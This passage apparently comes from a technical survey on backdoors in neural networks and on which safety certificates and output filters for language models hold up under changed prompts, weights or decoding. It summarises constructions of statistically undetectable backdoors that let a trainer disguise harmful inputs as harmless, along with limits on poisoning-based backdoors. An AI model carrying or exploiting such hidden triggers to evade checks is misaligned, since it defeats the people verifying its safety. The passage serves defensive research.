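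*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deeper networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The backdoor lets the trainer turn any input into a different one with almost the same output, which could help a harmful input pass as harmless. The honest and backdoored models are close in total variation, so even someone with unlimited computing power has little chance of telling them apart. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, the distance is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The construction doesn't cover today's chatbots, because their first layers are trained.

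Attackers who can only poison the training labels are weaker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that if a model can learn the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can learn it by running the same training. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. But the defender first has to find examples of the trigger, so the result doesn't provide a way to certify that a model has no backdoor.

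Some checks work without finding the trigger. Bounds on the answers to one prompt are still correct, because they use the actual weights and prompt. A completed sound proof over a set of inputs also rules out triggers in that set. Checking every answer can stop harmful text, whatever caused it, if the oracle recognises the harm. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues requires control over the random numbers in the first layer, so a customer who supplied those numbers would prevent this backdoor.

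### Which certificates survive which changes

In the table, "looser limit" refers to the corrections for a changed mix of prompts. The rows about filters assume that the filter itself stays the same.

| Certificate | New mix of prompts | Attacker chooses prompts | New model weights | New decoding settings | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem about the fixed-penalty optimum | Looser limit | No | No | No | No |
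| Held-out test of average cost or failure rate | Looser limit or retest | No | Retest | Retest | Retest on whole conversations |
| Sound bounds on the answers to one prompt | Yes | Only for that exact prompt | Recompute | Recompute | Recompute for each history |
| Proof that a filter blocks a set of inputs | Yes, inside the set | Yes, inside the set | Yes | Yes | Only inside the set |
| Filter that limits the learned cost of every answer | Yes | Yes, but not for harm the cost model misses | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it checks every turn |
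| Fixed list of answers that are safe after any prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
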